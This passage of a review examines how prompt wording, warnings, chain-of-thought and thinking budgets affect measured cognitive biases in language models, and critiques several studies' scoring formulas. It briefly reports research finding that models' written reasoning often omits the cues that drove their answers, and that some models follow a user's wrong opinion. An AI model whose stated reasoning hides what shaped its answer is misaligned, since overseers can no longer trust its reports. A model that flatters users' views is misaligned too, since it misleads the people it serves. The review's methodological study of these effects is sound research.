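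Separating the effects of the four additions would take a full factorial design, with 2⁴ = 16 versions of each scenario. Until someone runs one, the study supports writing a fuller prompt more strongly than it supports using particular phrases. The paper also recommends some specific wording changes, such as replacing "Do I need more than X of Y?" with a question about how much Y to get. This is sensible advice for a user, but it removes the anchor X from the question, so it cannot show that a model has become better at resisting anchors.

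### Appeals to care and fairness in legal judgments

Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, came closer to testing an appeal to rationality by itself, because they changed only the system message. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified criminal cases from Polish courts. Each case had one part suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence. The model rated the defendant's guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty), either only at the end or after each part. Legal professionals and lay people had done the same task in an earlier study.

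The order of the two parts should not affect the final rating. If G is the incriminating evidence and I the exonerating evidence, the rules of probability give the same joint probability whichever comes first:

$$P(G)\,P(I \mid G) = P(I)\,P(G \mid I)$$

A judge who applies these rules therefore reaches the same conclusion either way. The average final ratings under the basic instructions were these:

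| | Guilt evidence first | Guilt evidence last | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one rating | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o, two ratings | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2, one rating | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2, two ratings | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| People, one rating | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People, two ratings | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

Both models and people gave more weight to the evidence that came last, though GPT-5.2 did so the least. The extra rating pushed people's final ratings further toward the most recent evidence, lowering them when the exonerating part came last and raising them when the incriminating part did. GPT-4o's final ratings instead rose in both orders, by 0.70 and 1.27 points. In GPT-5.2 the extra rating made a difference only when the incriminating part came last. Bessis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have anchored on its own first answer, but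 they would need a version with an unrelated first question to distinguish this from the effect of answering twice.

They then tried three other system messages. The first cast the model as a legal expert and stressed impartiality, fairness and accuracy. The second told it to take its time and reason carefully, and the third also told it to be ready to justify its rating with details of the case. In GPT-4o, the second message reduced the order effect by 0.32 points, about a fifth of its usual size. The other two did not reliably change the order effect, and none of the three changed the effect of the extra rating.

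None of the messages helped GPT-5.2. Asking it to be ready to justify its rating increased the order effect by 0.39 points, roughly doubling it, and increased the effect of the extra rating by 0.23 points. The legal expert message increased the effect of the extra rating by 0.16 points, though this evidence is weaker (p = 0.018, among nine such comparisons).

Preparing to justify a rating might make a model rely more on details it can cite, and the most recent ones may be the easiest to use. That would explain the larger order effect in GPT-5.2, but GPT-4o did not show this increase. The models also had to reply with only a number, which limited what the requests could achieve and meant that asking for careful reasoning did not test written reasoning.

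### Naming the bias

None of those messages told the model that the order of the evidence was the problem. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, tested a more specific warning on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which newer models have since replaced. They borrowed two techniques from crowdsourcing, where employers use them to improve online workers' judgments. An awareness reminder (AwaRe) tells the model to answer "while being aware of order bias", or whichever bias is under test. Social projection (SoPro) asks for the answer the model believes most people would give.

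The models compared pairs of answers to the same question and chose the better one, judging each pair twice. To test for the bandwagon effect, the tendency to follow the majority, the prompt included a statement that 80% of people preferred one of the answers. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model chose the answer described as popular both times. Random choices would score 0.25.

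| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No addition | 0.524 | 0.214 |
| Request for a reason | 0.368 | 0.165 |
| AwaRe | 0.260 | 0.142 |
| SoPro | 0.955 | 0.255 |

The warning halved the score in GPT-3.5 and lowered it by a third in GPT-4. GPT-3.5 may not have made better choices, though, since its new score is almost exactly what random choices would produce. Its apparently very poor SoPro result doesn't really measure bias. The prompt asks what most people would prefer and also states what 80% of them prefer, so the popular answer is correct and GPT-3.5 was following its instructions by choosing it.

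A warning about order bias had almost no effect on the total bias. With the warning, the share of pairs for which GPT-4 chose the first position in both orders fell from 6.2% to 4.3%, but the share for which it chose the second position rose from 9.0% to 11.0%, so the total stayed at about 15%. In GPT-3.5 the total went from 24.2% to 23.6%. Sumita and colleagues conclude that AwaRe mitigates the biases they tested, but only the bandwagon effect changed much. In GPT-3.5, AwaRe slightly strengthened the preference for longer answers.

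The difference between order and popularity may lie in how easily a model can act on the warning. The bandwagon trigger is a separate sentence, which a model that recognizes the name of the bias can disregard. It can't skip the order of two answers in the same way, because one of them has to come first. Consistent with this explanation, Brucks and Toubia found that telling GPT-4 that the user had randomized the order barely changed its preference for the first option.

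AwaRe also requires the user to know in advance which bias to expect. In BiasBuster, a framework that Echterhoff and colleagues published in 2024, the model instead rewrites the prompt to remove whatever might bias the answer. In self-adaptive debiasing, which Lyu and colleagues proposed in 2025, the model first checks whether the prompt contains a bias and which one, then rewrites the prompt, and repeats the process if necessary.

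Having a model rewrite the prompt before answering may be useful in practice, but it can lower a bias score even if prompt style has no effect on the bias. If the rewriting deletes an anchor, the model answers a question with nothing in it to trigger the bias, and the score measures how well the model edits. The model may also delete a number that was relevant. A fair test would therefore include prompts whose apparent anchor is good information, and count how often the rewriting removes it.

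### Warnings across four families of bias

In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how warnings affect four families of bias in three models from 2024: GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They used one existing set of questions for each family and ran the models at temperature 0. The changes below are in percentage points, averaged across the models, and positive changes are improvements.

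| Family | Task | Warning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | Management decisions from the Malberg benchmark | Rely on objective facts and weigh all options fairly | −4.4 (accuracy) |
| Information processing | Choosing the better of two AI answers | Judge only content, because the order is random | −1.1 (accuracy), −0.9 (position independence) |
| Social | Questions about people from different groups | Avoid stereotypes and say "Unknown" if unsure | +5.9 (accuracy) |
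| Response | Survey questions with several options | The options are in random order | +40.5 (position independence) |

The enormous improvement in the last row is doubtful for two reasons. One is the formula for position independence, which depends on how often the model picks the first option:

$$\text{position independence} = 1 - 2\,\lvert p_{\text{first}} - 0.5 \rvert$$

The score is highest when the model picks the first option half the time. But many of these questions have more than two options, so a model with no preference for any position would pick the first in only 36.8% of cases and score about 0.74. Without a warning, the models picked it in about 78% of cases, which gives 0.44. Removing the bias completely would therefore have raised the score by about 30 points. A gain of 40.5 points takes it to about 0.85, which corresponds to picking the first option either 58% or 42% of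 the time. Both rates give the same score, although 58% would still be a considerable bias and 42% a slight one.

The second reason is that the warning may not have caused the change. In the published example, the original question asks whether living standards will get better, stay the same or get worse, in that order. The version with the warning also reorders the options, putting "stay the same" first and "get better" last. A model that expects living standards to improve would pick the first option in one version and the last in the other, and would seem to have lost its bias. The information-processing task avoids this problem because the models see every pair of answers in both orders. In that task, an even more explicit warning about order changed nothing.

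For judgment biases, accuracy means giving the same answer as in the control version, which has no trigger. This makes the fall of 4.4 points hard to interpret too. Suppose a model puts a project's chance of success at 60% with or without the trigger, and the warning makes it more cautious, lowering both answers to 50%. The style effect is zero, but accuracy falls if the researchers compare the 50% answer with the original control answer of 60%. To avoid this, the control version would have to contain the warning as well.

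The warning's effect also varied widely between biases. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 24.3% for framing. It fell from 42.8% to 21.8% for hyperbolic discounting (overvaluing immediate rewards) and from 82.4% to 62.8% for the disposition effect (the tendency to sell investments that have gained value and keep those that have lost it). The researchers suggest that the warning interferes with rules of thumb that work well for financial questions. A general shift toward caution could also explain these drops.

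All three models ranked the bias families in the same order: response biases were strongest, followed by information processing, judgment and social biases. The researchers take this as a sign that the pattern does not depend on one developer. However, each family is measured on a different scale. The 78% for response biases is the rate of picking the first option, which would be 36.8% by chance. The 51% for information processing is the share of pairs where the choice depended on the order, and the 20% for judgment is the share of estimates that moved by more than one step on an 11-step scale. The three models could agree on the ranking just because these scales differ.

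Adding a warning also makes one prompt longer than the other. This affected the classifiers that Huang and colleagues trained to detect bias in the models' internal activity. The classifiers were almost perfect even on the first layer of the network, where little processing of meaning has taken place, apparently because they had learned to detect the warning itself. The researchers then wrote matched pairs of instructions. Both instructions in a pair mention mental shortcuts, but one calls them "efficient and reasonable" and the other says they can lead to errors. The results in the table don't use these pairs; they compare a warning with no instruction. Repeating the behavioural tests with the matched pairs would show whether the content of a warning matters or whether any added instruction would have the same effect.

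### Better judgment or a given answer

The social warning shows how a prompt can give away the answer. The score covers only ambiguous stories, for which the right answer is always that the story doesn't give enough information. Telling the model to say "Unknown" if unsure therefore suggests the right answer, and a model that chose it every time would score 100%. The same set of questions includes a second version of each story that supplies the missing information, for example by stating which of two people has an illness. If a warning raised accuracy on the ambiguous stories without lowering it on these, the model would be distinguishing better between the two kinds. If accuracy on the second kind fell, the warning would only have made the model more likely to answer "Unknown".

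Calls for fairness could have a similar effect on Knipper and colleagues' representativeness scenarios. In one, Benjamin has tattoos and a baggy designer shirt, James is formally dressed, and the model has to say who is more likely to be a photographer. Only "it could be either" counts as an unbiased answer. A request to be objective and fair favours that answer, whatever the model would otherwise conclude about clothes and jobs.

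It may not even be the best answer. Another of the study's illustrations has an electrician and a therapist, one in overalls and the other in dress trousers, and asks who the therapist is. Let $e$ be the share of electricians who would wear the overalls and $t$ the share of therapists who would. If the two people dress independently, the odds that the person in dress trousers is the therapist are

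$$\frac{e\,(1 - t)}{t\,(1 - e)}$$

With invented shares of 50% for electricians and 5% for therapists, the odds are 19 to 1, so choosing the person in dress trousers is right 95% of the time, yet it counts as biased. The two jobs are equally common here and the clothes are the only evidence, whereas representativeness is an error when people let a description outweigh strong evidence about how common each job is. On questions like this, the rise in resistance from 0.442 to 0.507 could mean that the models became worse at using evidence.

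The standard of rationality also affects which choices under risk count as biased. Knipper and colleagues illustrate prospect theory bias with a choice between 100 coins for certain and a gamble worth 150 coins on average, and count the certain option as biased. In their two-scenario question, Bini and colleagues count a model that always takes the certain amount as rational. A prompt that makes a model more cautious could therefore increase its measured bias in the first study and reduce it in the second.

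Disrupting a model at random can lower its bias score. Huang and colleagues also tried to reduce bias in the Llama and Qwen models by editing their internal activity, subtracting a pattern they had linked to biased answers. This lowered the share of biased answers by 26 to 32%, but subtracting random patterns also lowered it, and the patterns linked to bias did only 1.6% better. In Qwen, the edit for judgment biases also lowered scores on tests of general ability by 19 points. A prompt can disrupt a model too, as the prospect theory summary that backfired in Bini and colleagues' study may have done.

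Telling these cases apart requires tasks in which the suspicious cue is sometimes worth following. For anchoring, a warning has improved the model's judgment if it lowers the index for random numbers but not for figures from a reliable source. If the index falls equally for both, the warning has made the model ignore numbers, and its estimates will be worse whenever the number is reliable. A test of the bandwagon effect could make the popular answer the better one in half the pairs and measure the share of correct choices.

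## Asking the model to reason before it answers

Psychologists often explain biases as errors of fast, automatic judgment ("System 1") that slow, deliberate reasoning ("System 2") can correct. If language models work similarly, a model that reasons for longer before it answers should show less bias.

Deliberation does not reliably reduce bias in people, however. Tversky and Kahneman paid subjects for accuracy, which should have encouraged effort, but the payments did not reduce anchoring. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) discusses motivated reasoning, which becomes more biased the longer it continues. For example, someone who opposes a ban and reads figures showing that crime fell in cities with the ban may keep reasoning until they find a way to dismiss the figures.

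Experimenters have three ways to vary how much a model deliberates:

- An answer-only instruction asks for the answer without an explanation.
- A chain-of-thought instruction, such as "Let's think step by step", asks for written reasoning before the answer.
- A thinking budget limits how many tokens a reasoning model may spend thinking. Developers train these models to write a passage of reasoning before they reply.

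The budget is a setting, like temperature, while the two instructions are part of the prompt style.

### Puzzles with a correct answer

*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) tested people and ten OpenAI models on 150 new puzzles of the bat-and-ball type. The earliest models mostly failed to understand the puzzles. The largest GPT-3 models understood them well enough to give the tempting wrong answer, and did so more often than people. ChatGPT largely avoided this error.

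| | Correct | Tempting error | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| GPT-3 told to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| ChatGPT-4 told not to explain | 88% | 10% | 2% |

Telling GPT-3 to use algebra cut tempting errors by 51 points, but correct answers rose by only 23. The model made other mistakes instead, so a score that counted only tempting errors would have overstated the benefit of reasoning.

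Both ChatGPT models usually wrote out their reasoning without being asked. They stopped entirely when the prompt asked for the shortest possible answer and no explanation. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not reliably change, and ChatGPT-4's fell by only 7 points, so most of the improvement over GPT-3 did not depend on written reasoning. Hagendorff and colleagues compare this improvement to a trained intuition, which GPT-3 could also acquire from examples. GPT-3's accuracy on puzzles about exponential growth rose from 12% to 92% after it was shown seven solved puzzles.

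A model can solve these puzzles with a few lines of arithmetic, but it cannot calculate the number of fjords in Norway that way. Success on the puzzles therefore does not show that reasoning would reduce anchoring.

### Thinking budgets and six biases

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, October 2026) tested whether longer reasoning reduces bias in management decisions. The study used 30 pairs of prompts from the Malberg benchmark, five for each of six biases. It ran each version ten times per setting at temperature 1, for 12,350 calls in all.

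The seven models came from four developers. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were each tested with and without thinking, so only the thinking differs in those two comparisons. The models in the other two pairs (DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking and ordinary versions of Qwen3) also differ in training.

The requested budget turned out to be a poor guide to how much the models thought. These are the average numbers of thinking tokens they used:

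| Requested budget | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed within its thinking-token budgets but never came close to using up the larger ones. GPT-5.1 did the same amount of thinking under all three positive budgets. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept thinking at a budget of zero, and exceeded the 1,024-token budget in 79% and 52% of calls, respectively. Kraishan therefore left out their zero-budget results and analysed the number of tokens the models actually used.

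The bias score is

$$s = k \cdot \frac{\mu_T - \mu_C}{n - 1}$$

where $\mu_T$ and $\mu_C$ are the average answers with and without the trigger, $n$ is the number of options, and $k$ sets the direction, as in the benchmark's own formula. On an 11-point scale, a shift of one step scores 0.1. To compare models with and without reasoning, Kraishan ignored the sign and averaged the size of the shift over all 30 items:

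| Family | Reasoning minus non-reasoning | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | about +0.03 | −0.024 to 0.088 |
| OpenAI | +0.056 | −0.014 to 0.140 |
| DeepSeek | +0.026 | −0.013 to 0.070 |
| Qwen | +0.015 | −0.046 to 0.079 |
| All four | +0.031 | −0.010 to 0.074 |

The reasoning models had slightly larger shifts in every family, but the difference could be due to chance. Any benefit from reasoning is probably small, because the lower end of the overall interval is a reduction of only a tenth of a step on an 11-point scale. The shifts also did not become reliably smaller as a model used more tokens. They grew in GPT-5.1, but that model used either no thinking tokens or about 117, so this only compares thinking with no thinking.

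For each bias, Kraishan also reports the average signed score across all models and budgets. A positive score is supposed to mean a shift in the same direction as the human bias.

| Bias | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Escalation of commitment (persisting because of earlier investment) | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
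| Confirmation | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to 0.005 |

Anchoring was positive in all seven models. Framing, escalation, confirmation and loss aversion were negative in all seven, but with five items per bias, only the framing result passed a stricter test. None of the six biases changed reliably with the number of thinking tokens.

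The negative scores may come from a mistake in the formula. Malberg and colleagues found an average framing score of +0.41 on the same benchmark. Kraishan suggests that newer models, repeated sampling or the small selection of items might explain the difference. But most of the benchmark's tests use the score $k(a_1 - a_2)/\max(a_1, a_2)$, which subtracts the treatment answer from the control answer, and Kraishan subtracts in the opposite order. Kraishan describes applying the benchmark's $k$ as specified. If that means the value of $k$ stayed the same, the scores on these tests would all have the wrong sign.

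The error might not affect anchoring, because the benchmark measures distance from the anchor. When a high anchor raises an estimate, both formulas give a positive score. Such an error would produce roughly this pattern, with anchoring in the human direction and nearly everything else reversed. Kraishan has released the analysis code, so someone could check this.

If most of the signs are wrong, the comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models would still hold, since it ignores the sign. Kraishan also reports a smaller finding, that the signed scores of Claude and GPT-5.1 became slightly more negative as they used more thinking tokens. Kraishan interprets this as a shift away from the human pattern, but if most of the signs are wrong, it could be a shift toward that pattern.

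### Prompts against anchoring

Kraishan also tried telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five items, by an average of 0.015, or about a tenth of its usual size. The drop was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Kraishan contrasts restating the numbers with extra thinking, which did not reduce anchoring, but five items are too few to show which works better.

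Earlier attempts to reduce anchoring by asking for reasoning had mostly failed. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (Lou and Sun, 2024; journal version 2026) tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o and found four remedies insufficient: chain-of-thought, thinking about general principles first, an instruction to ignore the hint, and reflection on the answer. It recommends giving the model hints from several sides, such as a low and a high number together, so that no single hint dominates.

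Putting both a low and a high anchor in the prompt changes the trigger, and it can hide anchoring without removing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would estimate 30 on its own and moves halfway toward any anchor. An anchor of 10 gives 20 and an anchor of 90 gives 60. If the prompt contains both and the model moves halfway toward their average, it answers 40. The gap between the low-anchor and high-anchor groups disappears, but the anchors pull the estimate as strongly as before. The answer improves only if the truth lies nearer the middle of the two anchors than the model's own estimate does.

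In their anchoring tests, Huang and colleagues asked two small models to think "carefully and cautiously" before answering. The share of questions with a clear anchoring effect rose slightly, from 34.7% to 36.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 40.0% to 43.0% in Qwen2.5 7B. But the system message also told the models to answer concisely and avoid full sentences, which left little room for written reasoning.

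A two-step prompt lowered the share of questions affected by the anchor to 24.7% in Llama. The prompt had the model first set itself a standard for rethinking the question. Just giving the model a chance to refine its answer raised the share to 38.4%, so an extra turn alone does not explain the drop. In Qwen, the two-step prompt made no overall difference. It helped when the model had compared the anchor with the answer, but it raised the share from 35% to half when the anchor was an irrelevant number.

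Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning offers some protection, partly because the reasoning models they tested had the lowest rates of anchoring. The difference is small, with Qwen3 showing clear anchoring on 22 of 100 questions and DeepSeek-R1 on 25, compared with 27 of 99 for GPT-4o. Qwen3 also answered each question only 30 times per anchor instead of 100, which makes an effect harder to detect.

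Reasoning models also appeared less anchored when models bargained over second-hand goods in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The study measured anchoring by how much worse the buyer did when the seller was instructed to open with a high price. The reasoning models o1 and QwQ-32B lost less as buyers. They may have resisted the opening price or just bargained harder.

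### Where reasoning helps and where it backfires

Reasoning models choose more rationally than conversational models between gambles with stated payoffs, where the best choice can be calculated, as in the puzzles. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people and with an ideal agent that always picks the gamble with the highest average payoff. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated with the ideal agent's at 0.86 or more, and those of the leading conversational models at less than 0.5. Training for mathematical reasoning seems to explain much of the difference, since a mathematical version of Qwen2.5 7B was far closer to the ideal agent than the ordinary version.

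Ge and colleagues also report that gain and loss wording hardly affected the reasoning models, but their score does not measure the framing effect in the disease problem. For a single pair of gambles, the score is

$$1 - \lvert p_{\text{gain}} - (1 - p_{\text{loss}}) \rvert$$

where each $p$ is the share of answers that choose the same option. The score is highest when a preference reverses between gains and losses. This makes sense if every payoff changes sign, because the better gamble then becomes the worse one. But Tversky and Kahneman's students, who chose the sure option in 72% and 22% of cases, would score 0.94, which is almost perfect consistency. This may be why people seemed less sensitive to framing than conversational models, a result that surprised Ge and colleagues.

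Calculation may not prevent bias when the numbers are presented in a story. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models' choices followed prospect theory in many verbal scenarios, but not when the same kind of choice appeared in purely mathematical form. The wording of the scenario affected choices much more than whether a model attempted a formal calculation, and its effect was clearest in a thinking version of Claude.

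Asking for reasoning can also increase a bias. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated how strongly an option's position affected choices in four small models, with 0 meaning no effect:

| Model | Without reasoning | With chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.31 | −1.14 |

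Asking the models to reason before answering made the effect several times stronger in all four, and reversed its direction in Qwen3. Brucks and Toubia had found that asking GPT-4 for an explanation weakened its preference for the first option, so the instruction does not affect every model in the same way.

Switching thinking on can improve results without reducing bias. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), models tried to discover hidden rules over several turns. The Qwen3 models were more successful in thinking mode, but one measure of their confirmation bias did not improve. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) switched thinking on and off in three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B. In both settings, sources with impossible statistics influenced the models almost as much as sources with valid ones.

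*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. It tracked the gap between a model's predictions for two versions of a case that should receive the same answer as the model reasoned. If biased reasoning appeared partway through, the gap grew as the model continued. Otherwise, it stayed near zero or shrank. On this account, thinking makes a model more confident in whatever its reasoning already contains. The study concerned social bias, but the same could happen with an anchor if the model's reasoning starts from it.

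### Why the written reasoning is weak evidence

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) examines gpt-oss-20b's reasoning to find out why it gave biased answers. When the model reasoned for longer, it sometimes made up details to support its first guess and became more confident, which the paper describes as confirmation bias. The text fits that description, but it does not show that the invented details produced the answer, because the model may have settled on an answer and then written a justification.

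The written reasoning can also leave out what changed the answer. Kraishan cites Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that models can justify answers without mentioning the cues those answers depended on. He also cites Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models mention the hints that influenced them in only a minority of cases. An anchor may therefore have affected an estimate even if the model's reasoning never refers to it.

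A model's mention of an anchor is equally hard to interpret, because the model may be rejecting it. Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor less often on questions where it showed little anchoring. They suggest that other information had diluted the anchor's influence. But ignorance of the subject could explain both the mentions and the anchoring, because a model that knows little has little else to write about and little reason to depart from the anchor. In Kraishan's test, making models restate the anchor reduced anchoring, if it had any effect.

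Rerunning the prompt with a different anchor gives better evidence, because it shows directly whether the answer depends on the anchor. To test the reasoning itself, an experimenter can edit a number or step in it, let the model continue from there, and see whether the answer changes.

### Comparing answer-only and reasoning scores

A model may reason even when told to give only the answer. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open models to give only the final answer to problems in mathematics, logic and language. On average, 43% of a model's replies to grade-school mathematics problems ran past 16 tokens, with rates ranging from 0% to 100% across models. Many of the long replies contained reasoning.

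To prevent this, Ariel and colleagues wrote the opening of the answer themselves and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens. For Qwen4-Max, a commercial model whose reasoning mode they had switched off, chain-of-thought improved accuracy on competition mathematics by 2.7 points over the requested answers but by 16.0 points over the forced ones. Across the 29 models, switching between these two baselines changed which model gained more from chain-of-thought in about one pair in five.

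The same problem can distort a style effect. Let $b_0$ be a model's bias score without reasoning and $b_1$ its score with reasoning. If a share $w$ of its answer-only replies contain reasoning anyway, the experimenter measures

$$b_{\text{answer-only}} = (1 - w)\,b_0 + w\,b_1$$

and the apparent effect of asking for reasoning is

$$b_1 - b_{\text{answer-only}} = (1 - w)(b_1 - b_0)$$

Suppose reasoning lowers a framing score from 50 points to 20, and the model reasons in 80% of its answer-only replies. The answer-only score is then 26, so asking for reasoning seems to lower the bias by 6 points instead of 30. Qwen4-Max gave long replies to 79% of the questions, and the same correction reduces its 16.0-point gain to 3.4, close to the 2.7 that Ariel and colleagues measured. They did not test bias tasks, and the correction assumes that the model reasons equally often with and without the trigger.

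The non-reasoning models in Kraishan's comparison may also have reasoned in their visible replies before answering. The prompts specified how to write the final choice but did not rule out reasoning before it, and the thinking-token count would still be zero. If they did reason this way, the study compared two forms of reasoning and could have missed a benefit of reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) proposes checking this more directly by counting how often a model still writes explicit inferences before its answer when its thinking mode is off.

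Reasoning also changes what a model's answer probabilities mean. Without reasoning, an experimenter can read the probability of each option directly from the model. With reasoning, the probability of an answer $a$ is an average over every text $r$ that the model might write first:

$$P(a) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(a \mid r)$$

Suppose a model is equally likely to argue for A or B, and then chooses the option it argued for 99% of the time. In any single run the model looks almost certain of its answer, but over many runs it chooses each option half the time. Measuring a reasoning model's bias therefore requires many complete runs, each with new reasoning.

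According to Ariel and colleagues, users can no longer turn off reasoning in the flagship models of three leading developers. An answer-only result for one of these models depends on whether the experimenter asked for a direct answer or began writing the answer for the model.

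## The user's own slant, earlier messages and the language of the prompt

Ordinary users say what they think the answer is, build assumptions into their questions, chat for a while before they ask, and write in their own language. Experimenters' templates include none of these things.

### A biased message before the task

Weerasekara and colleagues tested whether a user's bias carries over to a model by putting a user's message before management decision tasks from the Malberg benchmark. The tasks tested nine biases: anchoring, availability, the bandwagon effect, confirmation bias, framing, in-group bias (favouring one's own group), loss aversion, the planning fallacy (underestimating the time and cost of a project) and status quo bias (preferring to leave things as they are). Each message showed either the bias under test or one of the other eight, giving 81 combinations with 300 messages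 each. A language model wrote the messages, and three models checked that each one clearly showed the intended bias.

Eight models did every task at temperature 0 with no earlier message, after a neutral message, and after a biased message. In each condition they answered both the control and the treatment version, so the trigger stayed the same and the earlier message was part of the prompt style. The table gives the average absolute value of the bias score.

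| Model | No message | Neutral message | Biased message | Change from none to biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.350 | 0.436 | 0.401 | +0.051 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.367 | 0.414 | 0.407 | +0.040 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.467 | +0.034 |
| Phi-4 | 0.437 | 0.488 | 0.470 | +0.033 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.342 | 0.400 | 0.372 | +0.030 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.424 | 0.485 | 0.446 | +0.022 |
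| GPT-4o | 0.378 | 0.397 | 0.378 | 0.000 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.393 | 0.293 | 0.330 | −0.064 |

A biased message raised the score in six models, but a neutral message raised it more in five of them. Having any earlier message mattered most. The conversation also split the scenario into two parts with a reply from the model in between, which may have contributed. More erratic answers may have contributed too, because they raise an absolute score even if the bias stays the same.

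The effect of the neutral message is also less certain than the reported statistics suggest. Each scenario has one neutral message, which the analysis counts nine times, once for each bias a user could show. The 24,300 rows therefore contain only 2,700 different comparisons. Counting each comparison once reduces the t statistic for Llama 3.1 8B from 13.3 to about 4.4, which is still clear evidence, but GPT-4o's rise of 0.019 may be due to chance.

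Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that biased messages had less effect than neutral ones because models learn in training to resist an obvious bias. The scoring formula offers another explanation, because in most tests it divides by the larger of the two answers. Suppose a model allocates 40% of a budget without the trigger and 60% with it, a score of 20/60, or 0.33. If an enthusiastic user raises both answers by 20 points, the score falls to 20/80, or 0.25, although the trigger shifts the answer as far as before. (An appendix describes a different scoring method, which gives each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, and it is unclear which one produced the table.)

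The planning fallacy was the only bias that grew in all eight models after a biased message. Compared with a neutral message, biased messages reduced the bandwagon effect and availability bias the most, and hardly changed anchoring or confirmation bias.

Users did not generally pass on their own bias to the models. In Llama 3.1 8B, a message showing the same bias as the task lowered the score by 0.020 compared with a neutral message, and a message showing a different bias lowered it by 0.026. The other models showed no reliable difference either.

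The planning fallacy may be an exception. A separate analysis compared messages showing this bias with a weighted mix of the other eight kinds, and gave p = 0.000 in seven of the eight models. With only eight kinds to compare against, that p-value means only that the matching message had the largest effect of the nine, which would happen by chance one time in nine. Agreement between seven models is stronger evidence, although they were all given the same messages.

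### An opinion added to the question

Weerasekara and colleagues add the user's message to a separate trigger. Other studies use the user's opinion as the trigger and measure how far accuracy falls. Sun and Kok (2024), in *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts*, added a sentence to the end of two-option questions and asked the models to think step by step. One set of questions asked whether a made-up sentence about sport was plausible (A) or implausible (B). The table gives the accuracy without the added sentence, then the change in percentage points with it.

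| Addition | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 82.0% | 79.7% | 74.8% |
| "I think the answer is (A)" | +0.3 | −3.3 | −18.7 |
| "I think the answer is (B)" | −0.7 | −7.3 | −14.3 |
| The user thinks the statement is wrong | −0.3 | −6.0 | −24.2 |
| The user thinks the statement is true | −2.7 | −2.3 | −16.2 |
| A recent news article supports the statement | −1.3 | −1.7 | −2.2 |

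Sun and Kok class the suggested letters as confirmation bias and the other three additions as availability bias. These labels describe an imagined user rather than an error in the model. A user who suggests B gives the same opinion as one who calls the statement wrong, but the first is classed as confirmation bias and the second as availability bias. When the user called the statement wrong, Mistral's accuracy fell to 50.7%. If about half the statements were plausible, agreeing with the user every time would have given roughly the same accuracy.

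Net accuracy can also hide how often a model changes its answer. When the user is right, agreeing with them raises the score and offsets losses on other questions. This may be why Mistral's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about company finances fell 22.7 points when the user suggested B, but only 2.4 points, which could be chance, when the user suggested A.

Sun and Kok also report that the models' internal attention shifted toward the wrong option after a biased prompt. They measured this by adding up the attention to every letter B in the prompt. The suggestion adds another B, so some increase would occur even if the suggestion had no influence.

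### Wrong opinions in medicine

Medical exam questions have agreed answers, which makes it easier to measure how much accuracy a model loses by following a wrong opinion. An early test, *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* (2024), rewrote 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam to include biases common among doctors. GPT-4 was the least affected of the six models tested, while Llama 2 70B lost much of its accuracy.

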